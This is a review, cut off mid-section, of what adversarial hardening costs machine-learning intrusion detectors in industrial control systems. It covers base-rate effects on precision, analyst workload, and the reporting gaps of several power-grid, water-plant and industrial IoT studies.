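# What hardening costs machine-learning intrusion detectors in critical infrastructure

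## Intrusion detectors, hardening and the kinds of cost

An industrial control system consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process, such as a power grid, a water plant or a factory line. Early systems had no digital connection to the outside world. Operators have since linked many of them to office networks and the internet, partly for remote monitoring and maintenance, which gave attackers a way in. Encryption and authentication would prevent some attacks, but adding them to an old plant can mean shutting it down or replacing hardware that its owner expected to run for up to 30 years. An intrusion detector is easier to add because it only reads data from the plant and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. A learned intrusion detector uses data, rather than hand-written rules, to learn how to tell attacks from normal network traffic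 or normal plant readings.

Attackers can alter an input so that such a detector misjudges it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Hardening is any measure meant to keep the detector working despite such attempts, but it can have drawbacks. The hardened detector may get more ordinary data wrong, raise more false alarms, or need more computing and more people. How serious these drawbacks are depends on a few ratios that are easy to misread, mostly because attacks are so rare.

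### Packets and plant readings

*On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) uses a water tank to explain control systems. A motorised valve lets water in and a pump sends it on to the next stage. One sensor measures the water level, and two flow meters measure inflow and outflow. A programmable logic controller, a ruggedised industrial computer, repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with a target and commands the valve and pump accordingly. The tank belongs to SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators, where researchers stage attacks and record the results. The US standards institute NIST classes industrial control systems as "operational technology", a category that also includes building automation and transport systems.

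A detector can be placed on the network between the controller and the devices. Much industrial traffic is unencrypted, and Modbus, a common industrial protocol, does not authenticate commands by default, so a device cannot check who sent them. A network-based detector reads features of each packet, such as its source, destination, length, type of command and perhaps the value the command sets. Wolsing gives the example of Perez and colleagues, who trained standard classifiers on Modbus packets from a miniature gas pipeline. Their detectors classify every packet.

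Other detectors ignore the packets and read the state of the process itself, meaning valve positions, pump states, levels and flows. In Wolsing's second example, Feng and colleagues had software search records of normal operation for rules that always hold, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the water level is below its maximum". Any breach of a rule raises the alarm. (A few detectors read data from inside the devices, for instance how long a controller takes to run its program, but control hardware seldom has capacity to spare.)

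The choice affects which attacks a detector can catch. A network-based detector can flag an unknown laptop or a flood of packets before an attack has any physical effect. It may struggle with a valid command that arrives at the wrong time, such as an order to close a dam's floodgate in flood season. A detector that reads the process catches such an attack by its physical effect, however the attacker got in, but only once that effect appears. Wolsing found that this can take a while in the SWaT recordings.

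Plant readings also constrain each other, and this matters later for how hard a detector is to fool. Suppose an attacker shuts the inlet valve and feeds the operators a constant water level, so that the tank drains without anyone noticing. Physics ties the readings together:

rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

With the valve shut and the pump running, the right-hand side is negative while the reported level stays flat. A detector that has learned this relation can catch the contradiction, unless the attacker also falsifies the flow readings. So a claim that a detector resists manipulation means little unless we know how many readings the attacker could alter and whether the altered readings had to agree with each other.

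### Learning from attacks, or only from normal days

Detectors also differ in their training data. Perez and colleagues used a classifier, which learns to tell harmless data from malicious data by training on labelled examples of both. Feng and colleagues used an anomaly detector, which trains only on normal operation and raises an alarm when data deviate from it.

The classifier usually has the easier job, since it is trained on examples of what it should find. But those examples are hard to collect, because attacking a working water plant to get them is undesirable. Attacks on industrial systems also tend to target one facility, so examples of past attacks may be of little help in detecting later ones. Wolsing points out a related weakness in how researchers test these classifiers. Perez and colleagues shuffled their packets at random before splitting them into training and test data, so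 the training data probably included samples of every attack. A high score in such a test shows that the detector recognises old attacks, but not whether it would detect a new one.

An anomaly detector can be trained without examples of attacks, and it can in principle catch new ones. SWaT suits this kind of training because the plant ran for eleven days, seven of them undisturbed and four with 36 attacks. But seven days do not cover everything a healthy plant does. Unusual but harmless operation looks like a deviation, and so does a worn-out sensor. Anomaly detectors therefore have a false-alarm problem even before hardening.

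### Counting the mistakes

Every verdict of a detector falls into one of four boxes. Together they make up the confusion matrix.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Harmless event | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks that the detector flags |
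| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless events that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are real attacks |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | the harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | share of all events that it labels correctly |

False positive rate and precision both concern false alarms, but the first divides by the number of benign events and the second by the number of alarms. Much of the confusion in this field starts with that difference, and inconsistent naming adds to it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected published definitions of "false alarm rate" and found papers that use it for the false positive rate, for the share of alarms that are false, for the share of attacks missed, and for an average of two of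 these. Papers also used "detection rate" inconsistently, sometimes to mean precision. One survey he examined compared detectors on figures that the original papers had computed with different formulas.

Studies of hardening measure accuracy in two ways. Clean accuracy is measured on test data, both normal and attack, that nobody has altered to mislead the detector. Robust accuracy is the share of test data that the detector still classifies correctly when an attacker has altered the data within stated limits, such as which readings can be changed and by how much.

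None of these numbers is a fixed property of a detector, because most detectors produce a score and then compare it with a threshold. In *Towards Cost-Balanced Intrusion Detection in OT Environments*, Morin and Moore use a detector that gives every packet an anomaly score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold that people choose. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. Each threshold yields one pair of false positive rate and detection rate, called the operating point, and plotting all the pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The detector is useless at either end of the curve, where it flags everything (both rates are 100%) or nothing (both are zero).

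Comparing a detector before and after hardening can be misleading. Suppose the hardened version catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Hardening may have changed how well the detector can tell attacks from normal activity, or it may only have moved the detector to a different point on the same ROC curve, which the operator could have done by lowering the original detector's threshold. One operating point for each version isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the two versions need to be compared at the same false positive rate or by their full curves.

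### Why one percentage point matters so much

Morin and Moore tested their detector on simulated traffic from an electric utility, in which control stations poll remote units for voltage and breaker readings. Of the 364,817 packets in the data, 206 are malicious, which gives a base rate (the share of events that are attacks) of 0.056%, or about one in 1,770.

A hypothetical detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and hardening raises the false positive rate to 2% without changing anything else. These rates are round figures for illustration, but the packet counts are from the dataset.

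| | Before hardening (1%) | After hardening (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 204 | 204 |
| False alarms | 3,646 | 7,292 |
| Precision | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% |

After hardening, staff look at about 36 false alarms for each true one, up from about 18. The same change lowers accuracy from 99% to 98%, a drop most readers of a results table would accept.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the reasoning behind this in 2000. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

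precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When attacks are rare, b is close to 0 and 1 − b is close to 1, so the false positive rate carries far more weight than the detection rate. Axelsson considered a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them belonging to intrusions. Even with a perfect detection rate, the false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces precision from 66% to 58%, whereas keeping detection perfect but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

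The same pattern holds for the utility data. Cutting the imaginary detector's detection rate from 99% to 89% would lower precision from 5.3% to 4.8%, a smaller drop than adding one percentage point to the false positive rate would cause. The cut would also let about 20 more malicious packets through, a harm that precision barely reflects. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would need a false positive rate near 0.056%, roughly the base rate.

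A benchmark with too many attacks can hide all of this. In the gas-pipeline data that Perez and colleagues used, 60,048 of the 214,580 packets (28%) are malicious. On those data, the same imaginary detector would have a precision of 97.5% before hardening and 95.1% after. Precision or F1 measured on such data therefore shows little of the cost of hardening and gives almost no idea of what operators would face in a plant where attacks are rare.

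Accuracy is flawed in a different way, because software that never raises an alarm would score 99.94% on the utility data, higher than either version of the imaginary detector. Erbacher argues that the field should stop using accuracy altogether, since it gives a correctly ignored harmless packet the same weight as a caught attack. That seems right for traffic like the utility's. Accuracy is less misleading on data where attacks and harmless events are closer to balance, but such data are less like a plant's traffic.

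The base-rate argument has limits too. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective, and the result depends on what counts as one event. An attack that spans fifty packets needs only one alarm to prompt a response, and a person can dismiss a cluster of false alarms together, so counting incidents instead of packets can change the figures considerably. Still, the skew appears in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to precision, not the base rate.

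### What an attacker may try

The attacker's most obvious aim is to hide an attack by altering what the detector reads, either packet features or reported sensor values depending on the detector, until the malicious data pass as normal. This is harder in a plant than in image recognition, for example, because the altered attack still has to work. A command must remain valid, and an attack meant to overflow a tank must still overflow it.

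An attacker may instead target the staff, by setting off so many false alarms that they stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson mentions an old piece of security lore that one should try to get past a burglar alarm during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will be slack about a real one. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues describes a modern version, in which analysts cope with a steady stream of pointless alerts by suppressing whole categories of them or skimming for the severe ones, which leaves gaps for a capable intruder. A hardened detector that raises more false alarms on its own partly has the same effect, without any action by the attacker.

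The third possibility is to corrupt the training data. Axelsson recognized that an attacker who is present while an anomaly detector learns can teach it that malicious activity is ordinary. Classifiers face a similar risk if someone can insert records with wrong labels. The damage happens before the detector goes into service, and tests on clean data may not reveal it.

### Families of hardening, and what they can cost

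Adversarial training trains a detector on correctly labeled adversarial examples alongside ordinary data. Input cleaning runs the data through a filter or a second model that tries to remove any manipulation before the detector classifies it. Some designers combine several detectors, so that an attacker has to mislead more than one at a time. Others restrict the detector to features that an attacker would find hard to alter. A separate check can look for signs of tampering and pass suspicious inputs to a person. Certified methods guarantee mathematically that no alteration below a certain size will change the detector's output. The main remedy for corrupted training data is to screen the records before training.

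A drop in clean accuracy is the easiest effect of hardening to report, but for the reasons above it is close to useless alone. One also has to know whether the new errors are false positives or false negatives. If they are false positives, the false-alarm calculation for the utility applies. If they are false negatives, it matters which attacks the detector now misses, because an average can hide the complete loss of one type. Suppose ten of the 206 malicious packets in the utility data belonged to one rare kind of attack and the hardened detector missed all ten. The overall detection rate would fall by less than five percentage points and accuracy by about 0.003, but the detector would be useless to an operator who needed it to catch that attack.

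Security teams can also trade extra false alarms for extra missed attacks, or the reverse, by moving the detector's threshold. Morin and Moore note that teams commonly tune a detector until the number of alerts suits the staff they have. If hardening doubles the false alarms and nobody hires more people, the team will probably raise the threshold and miss more attacks. A study can therefore measure both kinds of error correctly and still describe a detector that nobody would run, if it uses a threshold no real team would keep.

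Hardening measures add computation at different stages. Adversarial training makes a detector take longer to train but need not slow it once finished. Cleaning inputs or running several detectors adds computation to every reading. Control hardware often has very little processing power, and Wolsing notes that some industrial exchanges complete a round trip in under a millisecond. A detector that analyses a copy of the traffic won't delay the process, but a slow one leaves operators less time to prevent damage, such as a tank overflowing. Delays are more serious if the detector is allowed to block traffic by itself, because both they and its false positives then affect the machinery, and blocking a harmless command may do more damage than the suspected attack.

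The remaining cost is staff time, which has to be paid for and which every false alarm uses up. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, says on its page *Security Information and Event Management* that many organisations in power generation already evaluate hundreds to thousands of false positives a day. Erbacher estimated how many analysts published detectors would require. He took the inbound traffic of one university campus, about 120 million packets an hour, and assumed that 0.37% of all packets would be false positives, a rate he considered good for the field. That gives about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the campus would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The estimate treats each wrongly flagged packet as a separate alert, though any sensible system would group them. But even if grouping cut the load a thousandfold, the campus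 would still need 37 analysts per shift just to dismiss false alarms, and a hardened detector with twice the false positive rate would require 74.

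## A power-grid classifier retrained on adversarial examples

A simple way to harden a classifier is to alter some attacks, label them as attacks and retrain the classifier with them included. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) tried this on data from a small power grid in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, which they believed was the first such study of an industrial control system. Retraining made their classifiers better at spotting altered attacks, but it is hard to tell whether it made them worse at anything else. Two similar studies from 2025 leave the same question unanswered.

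### How adversarial training works

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters until its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, is low on the training data. Adversarial training in its full form uses the loss on the worst altered version of each record:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a record, such as one set of grid measurements, and y is its correct label. θ stands for the detector's parameters, δ for an alteration to the record, and S for the set of alterations the attacker can make. Training alternates between searching S for the alteration that raises the current detector's loss the most and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered record. The search has to start over after each adjustment because the adjusted detector may have new weak spots. For a neural network, training with a ten-step search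 takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Anthi and colleagues generated altered samples only once, using a stand-in model, then added some of them to the training data and retrained the detector. This method also works for decision trees, which don't learn by small parameter adjustments. But it doesn't include a search for the retrained detector's own weak spots, so a good score afterwards shows only that the detector withstands alterations aimed at a different model.

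How much retraining harms a detector's performance depends partly on the share of altered samples in the training data. That share ranges from about 1% in one version of the power-grid study to half in a study of Internet-of-Things traffic. A larger share makes the detector differ more from one trained only on ordinary data.

The size of the alterations matters too. In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek attacked unhardened classifiers trained on the same power-grid data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, labelled 94.6% of clean records correctly. Its accuracy fell to 92.4% under a very small alteration, 88.0% under one fifty times as large and 72.0% under the largest. To protect against large alterations, a designer has to train the detector on attacks that may look much like normal operation, and it may then start flagging normal operation as well.

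Retraining also requires choosing which type of attack to train on, and a hardened detector can still fail against a type it wasn't trained on. For example, training on small changes to every reading may do little against large changes to a few.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in some settings no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a detector reads 100 weak features and one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and gives the correct label 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and averages +0.3 for attacks and −0.3 for harmless records, so its sign gives the correct label only about 62% of the time. The sign of the weak features' average is correct 99.9% of the time because their independent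 noise mostly cancels out.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can make the weak features of an attack look exactly like those of a harmless record. A detector that relies on their average then gets almost everything wrong. The strong feature remains reliable because a shift of 0.6 can't turn +1 into a negative number. A detector that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attacker, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

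More data or a cleverer model would not help. Consider a record whose strong feature points to an attack while its weak features look harmless. In clean data this is a harmless record with a misleading strong feature. Under manipulation it is usually a disguised attack. The detector has to give both the same answer, so every disguised attack it catches this way comes with false alarms on clean data. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and e is the error rate on clean data, then

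robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, a detector with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The result holds only if the strong feature is imperfect, the weak features are informative together, and the attacker can shift them by at least twice their average size. If the attacker in the example could reach only 10 of the 100 weak features, the average of all 100 would still be right about 99% of the time and the conflict would largely disappear. For a plant, the number of sensors an attacker can falsify therefore matters at least as much as the size of each change.

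Most of the evidence on whether real data behave like this comes from images. Su and colleagues (2018) compared 18 image classifiers in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and found that smaller alterations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to one of their fitted curves, the alteration needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the one needed at 60%. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) lists several other studies that found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and others showing that adversarial training can affect some classes much more than others.

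*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is avoidable. In common image datasets, pictures of different classes differ from each other by more than the alterations researchers usually allow, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. On this view, the observed losses come from imperfect training methods.

This reassurance probably doesn't apply to network traffic. Two packets can have identical features, and so no distance between them, even though one is a routine command and the other is the same command sent at a harmful moment. A detector that reads only those features will get one of them wrong even without an attacker. Process readings may be better separated, particularly where physics ties them together, but that would have to be measured for each dataset. The theory therefore gives a reason to check for a loss of clean accuracy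 in a plant, but not an estimate of its size.

### The power-grid case

Anthi and colleagues used data from a scaled-down grid at Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The grid has two generators and four relays that each control a circuit breaker. Each record has 128 features. Four measurement units supply 116 of them, mainly voltages, currents and phase angles, and logs supply the rest. Of the 78,377 records, 71% are malicious. The attacks include false commands to open a breaker, changed relay settings and injected readings that imitate a fault.

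Anthi and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and J48, a single decision tree. They assume the attacker is an insider, such as the chief network engineer, who has the data and knows which features the detector uses but not how it is configured. This attacker alters only malicious records. Some alterations made attacks easier to detect, but the most damaging ones lowered the F1 score by 16 percentage points for the random forest and 20 for J48. F1 here is the average of the scores for harmless and malicious records, weighted by the number of each. The paper's text gives the forest's F1 as 0.67 before the attack and 0.57 under attack, a fall of only 10 points, but its counts of correct and wrong labels give about 0.51 under attack, which matches the 16-point fall.

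In the journal version, published under the same title, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) report falls of only 6 and 11 points. The falls may be smaller partly because the test data changed. The 2020 test set had 22,362 malicious records and 8,989 harmless ones, and the later set kept the harmless records but cut the malicious ones to about 3,600. The attacker alters only malicious records, so the altered data had less weight in the average.

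The journal version's counts tell us more than its averages:

| | Harmless records flagged | Attacks detected, unaltered | Attacks detected, worst alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38% | 54% | 34% |
| J48 | 42% | 56% | 27% |

(The later tables in the paper swap the two classifiers' rows for harmless records. The rates here follow the first table, which matches the stated F1 scores.)

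So the attack cut the detection rate by 20 and 29 points, far more than the change in F1 suggests. The table also shows that these classifiers were unusable even before the attack, because they flagged two in five harmless records, too many for any control room to work with. The dataset isn't clearly the cause, since Mutua and colleagues got 84.7% clean accuracy on it with a random forest, compared with just under 60% calculated from the counts of Anthi and colleagues. However, Mutua and colleagues used equal numbers of harmless and malicious records.

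Anthi and colleagues took a random 10% of the altered test records from the most damaging setting, about 360 records, and added them to the 27,450 training records. They did this ten times with different samples and averaged the results. In the examples they give from other alteration settings, F1 reached 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for J48. The random forest improved in every setting, but J48 improved clearly in only about 30% of them. The 2020 version gives the same two scores even though its test data are different.

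The tests that showed the recovery were also not fully independent of the training data. The added samples came from the test set, so some records in the later tests were new alterations of attacks already used in training.

Neither version gives the retrained classifiers' scores on the unaltered test data, which are needed to judge how much retraining hurt performance on such data. One indirect clue is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the training data and tests on the part left out. In the journal version, the forest's cross-validated F1 was 0.94 both before and after retraining, and J48's rose from 0.87 to 0.89. About 99% of these data were unaltered, so retraining seems to have done little harm to performance in cross-validation. But the original forest scored 0.94 in cross-validation and only 0.61 on the test set, a gap that Anthi and colleagues don't explain, so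 cross-validation was a poor guide to performance on new data.

The retrained forest's F1 of 0.76 also implies that retraining reduced false alarms, assuming that the test again included the harmless records. If the forest had still flagged 38% of those records, its F1 could not have exceeded 0.74, even if it had caught every altered attack. Hardening may therefore have done no harm here, or even helped. But classifiers this poor had a lot of room to improve, so their result is weak evidence about how hardening would affect a good one.

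### A water plant and Internet-of-Things traffic

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) made 112,480 altered samples from a recording that contains attacks on SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment testbed. They trained three tree-based classifiers on these samples and 410,400 records of normal operation, then tested them on the unaltered recording with the attacks. The best accuracy was 95%. Mustafa and colleagues describe the test data as unused in training, but this is true only of the unaltered records, because the altered training samples came from the same recording.

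The 95% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because only 12% of the test records are attacks. A random forest that flagged nothing scored 88%. The gradient boosting classifier, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors, reached 95%. It raised no false alarms on 396,019 harmless records but missed 37% of the attack records. The paper lists that 37% as the false positive rate because it treats normal operation as the positive class, another instance of the naming confusion that Erbacher found.

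This experiment can't measure the drawbacks of hardening because it has no unhardened detector for comparison. The altered samples are the only attacks in the training data, so without them a classifier would have only normal operation to learn from. A baseline would have needed unaltered attacks to train on. Mustafa and colleagues also report no test on altered data, so the study doesn't establish that the classifiers became harder to fool. It is better read as a test of whether altered attacks can replace real ones in training.

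The Internet-of-Things study comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, trained XGBoost to classify network traffic as harmless or as one of nine types of attack. They kept 30% of the more than 13 million records for testing. They then added altered copies of the training records to the originals and retrained the detector. Altering the test records in the same way had cut the original detector's accuracy to 39.4%.

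In the text, Gurung and colleagues report that the retrained detector was 95.3% accurate on clean data and 94.5% accurate on altered data. They don't give the original detector's accuracy on clean data there, so the text doesn't show how much accuracy was lost through hardening. But the tables allow another reading. One lists 95.4% on clean data with no detector named, the next lists the 39.4% under attack, and a third lists 94.6% for the "adversarially trained model" with no data specified. The 95.4% could well belong to the original detector. If it does, and the 94.6% is also a clean score, hardening lowered accuracy on clean data by about 0.8 percentage points.

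The detector correctly recognises 98% of harmless records in the 95.4% result and 96% in the 94.6% result. On the second reading, hardening roughly doubled the false positive rate, from about 2% to about 4%, adding some 21,600 false alarms among the 1,080,385 harmless test records. On the first reading, the same figures describe what happens to the hardened detector under attack, and they do not show whether hardening itself raised the false positive rate.

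### A study with the missing comparison

In *Hardening Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems with Synthetic NetFlows*, Venturi, Galli and colleagues tested the original and hardened detectors on clean data. They point out that several similar papers skip this test and that other hardening methods have lowered performance on clean data. Their data are flow records, which summarise a connection by features such as its duration and the number of bytes exchanged. They trained a separate random forest for each of eight attack types, with 20 harmless records for every malicious one.

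To harden the forests, the researchers retrained them on altered attack records. A neural network condensed each flow record, together with information about related connections, into a short list of numbers, and separate random forests imperfectly reconstructed the records from these numbers. The reconstructed attacks were used for retraining. The test used a different kind of alteration, in which the attacker changes features such as duration or byte count. The average detection rate on these altered attacks rose from 65.4% to 82.7%, and the average F1 on clean data rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.987. Only the backdoor detector got worse on clean data, by 0.001.

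This is decent evidence that adversarial training doesn't always reduce performance on clean data, but two features of the design favour the hardened detectors. Their training sets were about twice as large, because Venturi and colleagues doubled the malicious records and then added harmless ones to keep the ratio. Some of the gain may come from the extra data. Venturi and colleagues also appear to have reconstructed every record in each collection, including those in the clean test set, so the hardened detectors may have trained on near-copies of their test attacks.

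F1 also doesn't show whether false positives or missed attacks changed. With 20 harmless records per attack, these scores imply that the false positive rate averaged at most about 0.2%, both before and after hardening. But even within that limit, on traffic like the electric utility's, with a base rate of 0.056%, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.14% would cut precision from about 53% to 29%, even if the detector caught every attack.

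The table sets out which scores each study gives for the original and the hardened detector.

| Study | Clean data: original | Clean data: hardened | Altered data: original | Altered data: hardened | Same alteration method in training and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthi and colleagues, 2021 version | F1 0.61 and 0.60 | not given | falls of up to 6 and 11 points | F1 up to 0.76 and 0.80 | yes, with other settings |
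| Mustafa and colleagues | no such detector | accuracy 95% | no such detector | not given | no test on altered data |
| Gurung and colleagues | unclear | about 95%, unclear which figure | accuracy 39.4% | about 95% according to the text | yes |
| Venturi and colleagues | F1 0.981 | F1 0.987 | detection rate 65.4% | detection rate 82.7% | no |

A retraining study that reports scores only on altered data can show that a detector recovers against alterations like those in its training set, but not how retraining affected its performance on clean data. If the training and test alterations come from the same method, the scores also reveal little about how the detector would handle other attackers. Measuring the effect on clean data requires the false positive and detection rates of both the original and retrained detectors on the same clean test set, with no altered copies of that set in the training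 data. Anthi and colleagues already had a clean test set and had run the original classifiers on it, so they would only have needed to run the retrained ones on it too.

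## An industrial IoT classifier that lost whole attack types

In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) tested their retrained detectors on unaltered data and reported scores for each type of attack. Retraining lowered their main detector's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the detector stopped recognising port scans, which intruders use to find out which services a machine runs, and began to mislabel most attacks of another type.

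### The experiment

The attacker in this study controls one device inside the network and alters its harmless messages to trigger false alarms and waste analysts' time. The paper includes a simulation of the resulting delays. Hardening therefore means training a detector to classify the altered messages as harmless, whereas Anthi and colleagues trained theirs to classify altered attacks as attacks.

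Ahsan and Liu chose detectors trained on Edge-IIoTset, a collection of traffic from a laboratory network of industrial Internet of Things devices. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2022) built the dataset and selected 61 features from 1,176 candidates. Each record is harmless or belongs to one of 14 attack types. About a fifth of the harmless packets are messages in MQTT, a lightweight protocol through which sensors publish readings to a server that passes them on to subscribers. None of the attacks use MQTT, so one might expect a detector to recognize these messages easily.

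The four detectors are neural networks that other researchers had published. Ahsan and Liu also contacted the researchers behind 15 papers without public code, but none replied. All four detectors classified the original MQTT messages almost perfectly. The main one, DCNNBiLSTM, labelled 80% of the altered messages as attacks, and the other three labelled all of them as attacks.

Ahsan and Liu then retrained each detector three times, adding 5, 10 or 25 altered messages for every 100 original MQTT messages. The middle ratio amounted to 8,302 altered messages in a dataset of about 1.9 million records, or only 0.4%. The researchers put a fifth of the altered messages into a robust test set and a fifth of the original data into a clean test set, and trained on the rest. According to the paper, every retrained version labelled the altered messages correctly.

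### What the main detector lost

Of the three retrained versions of DCNNBiLSTM, the one with the 10:100 ratio changed least overall. The table gives percentages on the clean test set before and after that retraining. Recall here is the share of a type's records that the detector labels correctly, so an attack flagged as the wrong type counts as an error.

| Type of record | Records | Precision | Recall | F1 |
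|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 272,800 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Port scan | 3,995 | 99 → 0 | 51 → 0 | 68 → 0 |
| SQL injection | 10,165 | 45 → 63 | 92 → 19 | 60 → 29 |
| Password attack | 9,987 | 90 → 44 | 14 → 89 | 24 → 59 |
| TCP flood | 10,012 | 83 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 83 |
| Malicious upload | 7,361 | 67 → 61 | 46 → 37 | 55 → 46 |
| All 15 types (accuracy) | 381,935 | | 95 → 94 | |

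SQL injection inserts database commands into a website's input, and a TCP flood overwhelms a machine with connection requests. The nine types not in the table changed less, except for a rare one with 171 records, whose F1 rose from 58 to 66.

Ahsan and Liu write that F1 fell for eight attack types and rose for two, but their table shows seven falls and three rises. The table marks the rise from 24 to 59 for password attacks with a downward arrow, and the text apparently counts it as a fall. The error matters because this is by far the largest gain in the table, and it is closely tied to the collapse in F1 for SQL injection.

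SF-CNN-LSTM, another of the four, behaved almost identically. With the same ratio, its F1 for port scans fell from 65 to 0, its recall for SQL injection fell from 91 to 19, and its F1 for password attacks rose from 27 to 59. CNN-LSTM-GRU still detected all its attack types and its accuracy stayed at 97%, but it seems to have learned the least about the attack. When Ahsan and Liu altered messages with topic labels that had not appeared in training, CNN-LSTM-GRU recognised only 34.7% of them as harmless, while the other two recognised all of them.

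The last detector, Hybrid CNN-LSTM, fell from about 97% accuracy to about 52%, even with the smallest addition of altered messages. If its test data had the same mix of records as DCNNBiLSTM's, 71% harmless and 29% attacks, software that called everything harmless would have scored 71%. Even if the detector had missed every attack, its remaining errors would be false alarms on more than a quarter of the harmless records, which would make it unusable in a control room. Ahsan and Liu suggest that its 18 features, none of them specific to MQTT, were too few, but they give no breakdown by type to check this against.

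### Why the average barely moved

Harmless records make up 272,800 of the 381,935 in the clean test set, or 71.4%. DCNNBiLSTM labels practically all of them correctly before and after retraining, so they contribute about 71 percentage points to its accuracy both times. Port scans are only about 1% of the records, so a detector that went from recognising every port scan to missing them all would lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

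But the harmless records are only half of the explanation. Multiplying each change in recall by the number of records shows where the correct labels went:

- SQL injection: about 7,420 fewer correct labels
- port scans: about 2,040 fewer
- password attacks: about 7,490 more
- everything else: about 850 fewer in total

In total, there are about 2,820 fewer correct labels, or 0.74% of the test set, which matches the 0.739-point drop in the paper's weighted average recall. The overall drop is small because the gain on password attacks almost exactly offsets the loss on SQL injection. It is still small when the harmless records are excluded, with the share of attacks named correctly falling from about 82% to 79%.

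The equally weighted average F1 across the 14 attack types fell from 75.6 to 69.9. This reflects the loss better than the one-point drop in accuracy, but it still doesn't show that the classifier no longer detected one type at all.

### The false alarms that rounding could hide

The row for harmless records matters most to an operator, but the paper rounds it to whole percentages, so a reported recall of 100% could be as low as 99.5%. On 272,800 harmless records, that could mean up to about 1,360 false alarms. Retraining could have raised the number of false alarms from zero to about 1,360, or lowered it by as much, without changing the table.

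The paper's "100%" could mean a false positive rate of either zero or 0.5%. At zero, every alarm would be real. But at the electric utility from Morin and Moore's data, where about one packet in 1,770 is malicious, a rate of 0.5% would mean that only one alarm in ten was real, even if the detector caught every attack.

The near-perfect score also may not measure intrusion detection at all. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) reports a formatting flaw in Edge-IIoTset. When a packet lacks a certain field, the normal traffic files record "0" and the attack traffic files record "0.0". The dataset's preprocessing steps treat these as different values in four columns, any one of which separates all normal records from all attacks. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score by learning which file a record came from.

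Galal doesn't discuss Ahsan and Liu, but the flaw probably affects their results too. DCNNBiLSTM, SF-CNN-LSTM and CNN-LSTM-GRU all use at least three of the four columns. Galal reports that the larger Edge-IIoTset file has 1,909,671 records after the standard cleaning, and DCNNBiLSTM's clean test set is exactly a fifth of that, rounded up. With the formatting corrected, Galal's best model separated normal traffic from attacks in the larger file with 96.9% accuracy, down from 100%.

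If DCNNBiLSTM relied on the same marker, retraining was unlikely to affect how it separated harmless records from malicious ones, because the marker stayed in the data. In that case, the experiment could not measure how many false alarms hardening adds. The losses among attack types are a separate matter, because the marker is little help in telling a port scan from a flood. Three of its four columns hold the same value for every attack record, and the fourth does for nearly all of them.

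### Why a few added samples moved other attack types

Ahsan and Liu asked why such a small addition made the detector fully resistant to the altered messages, and why it harmed detection of unrelated attack types. To find out, they tried to draw DCNNBiLSTM's decision boundaries, the borders in feature space where its classification changes from one type to another.

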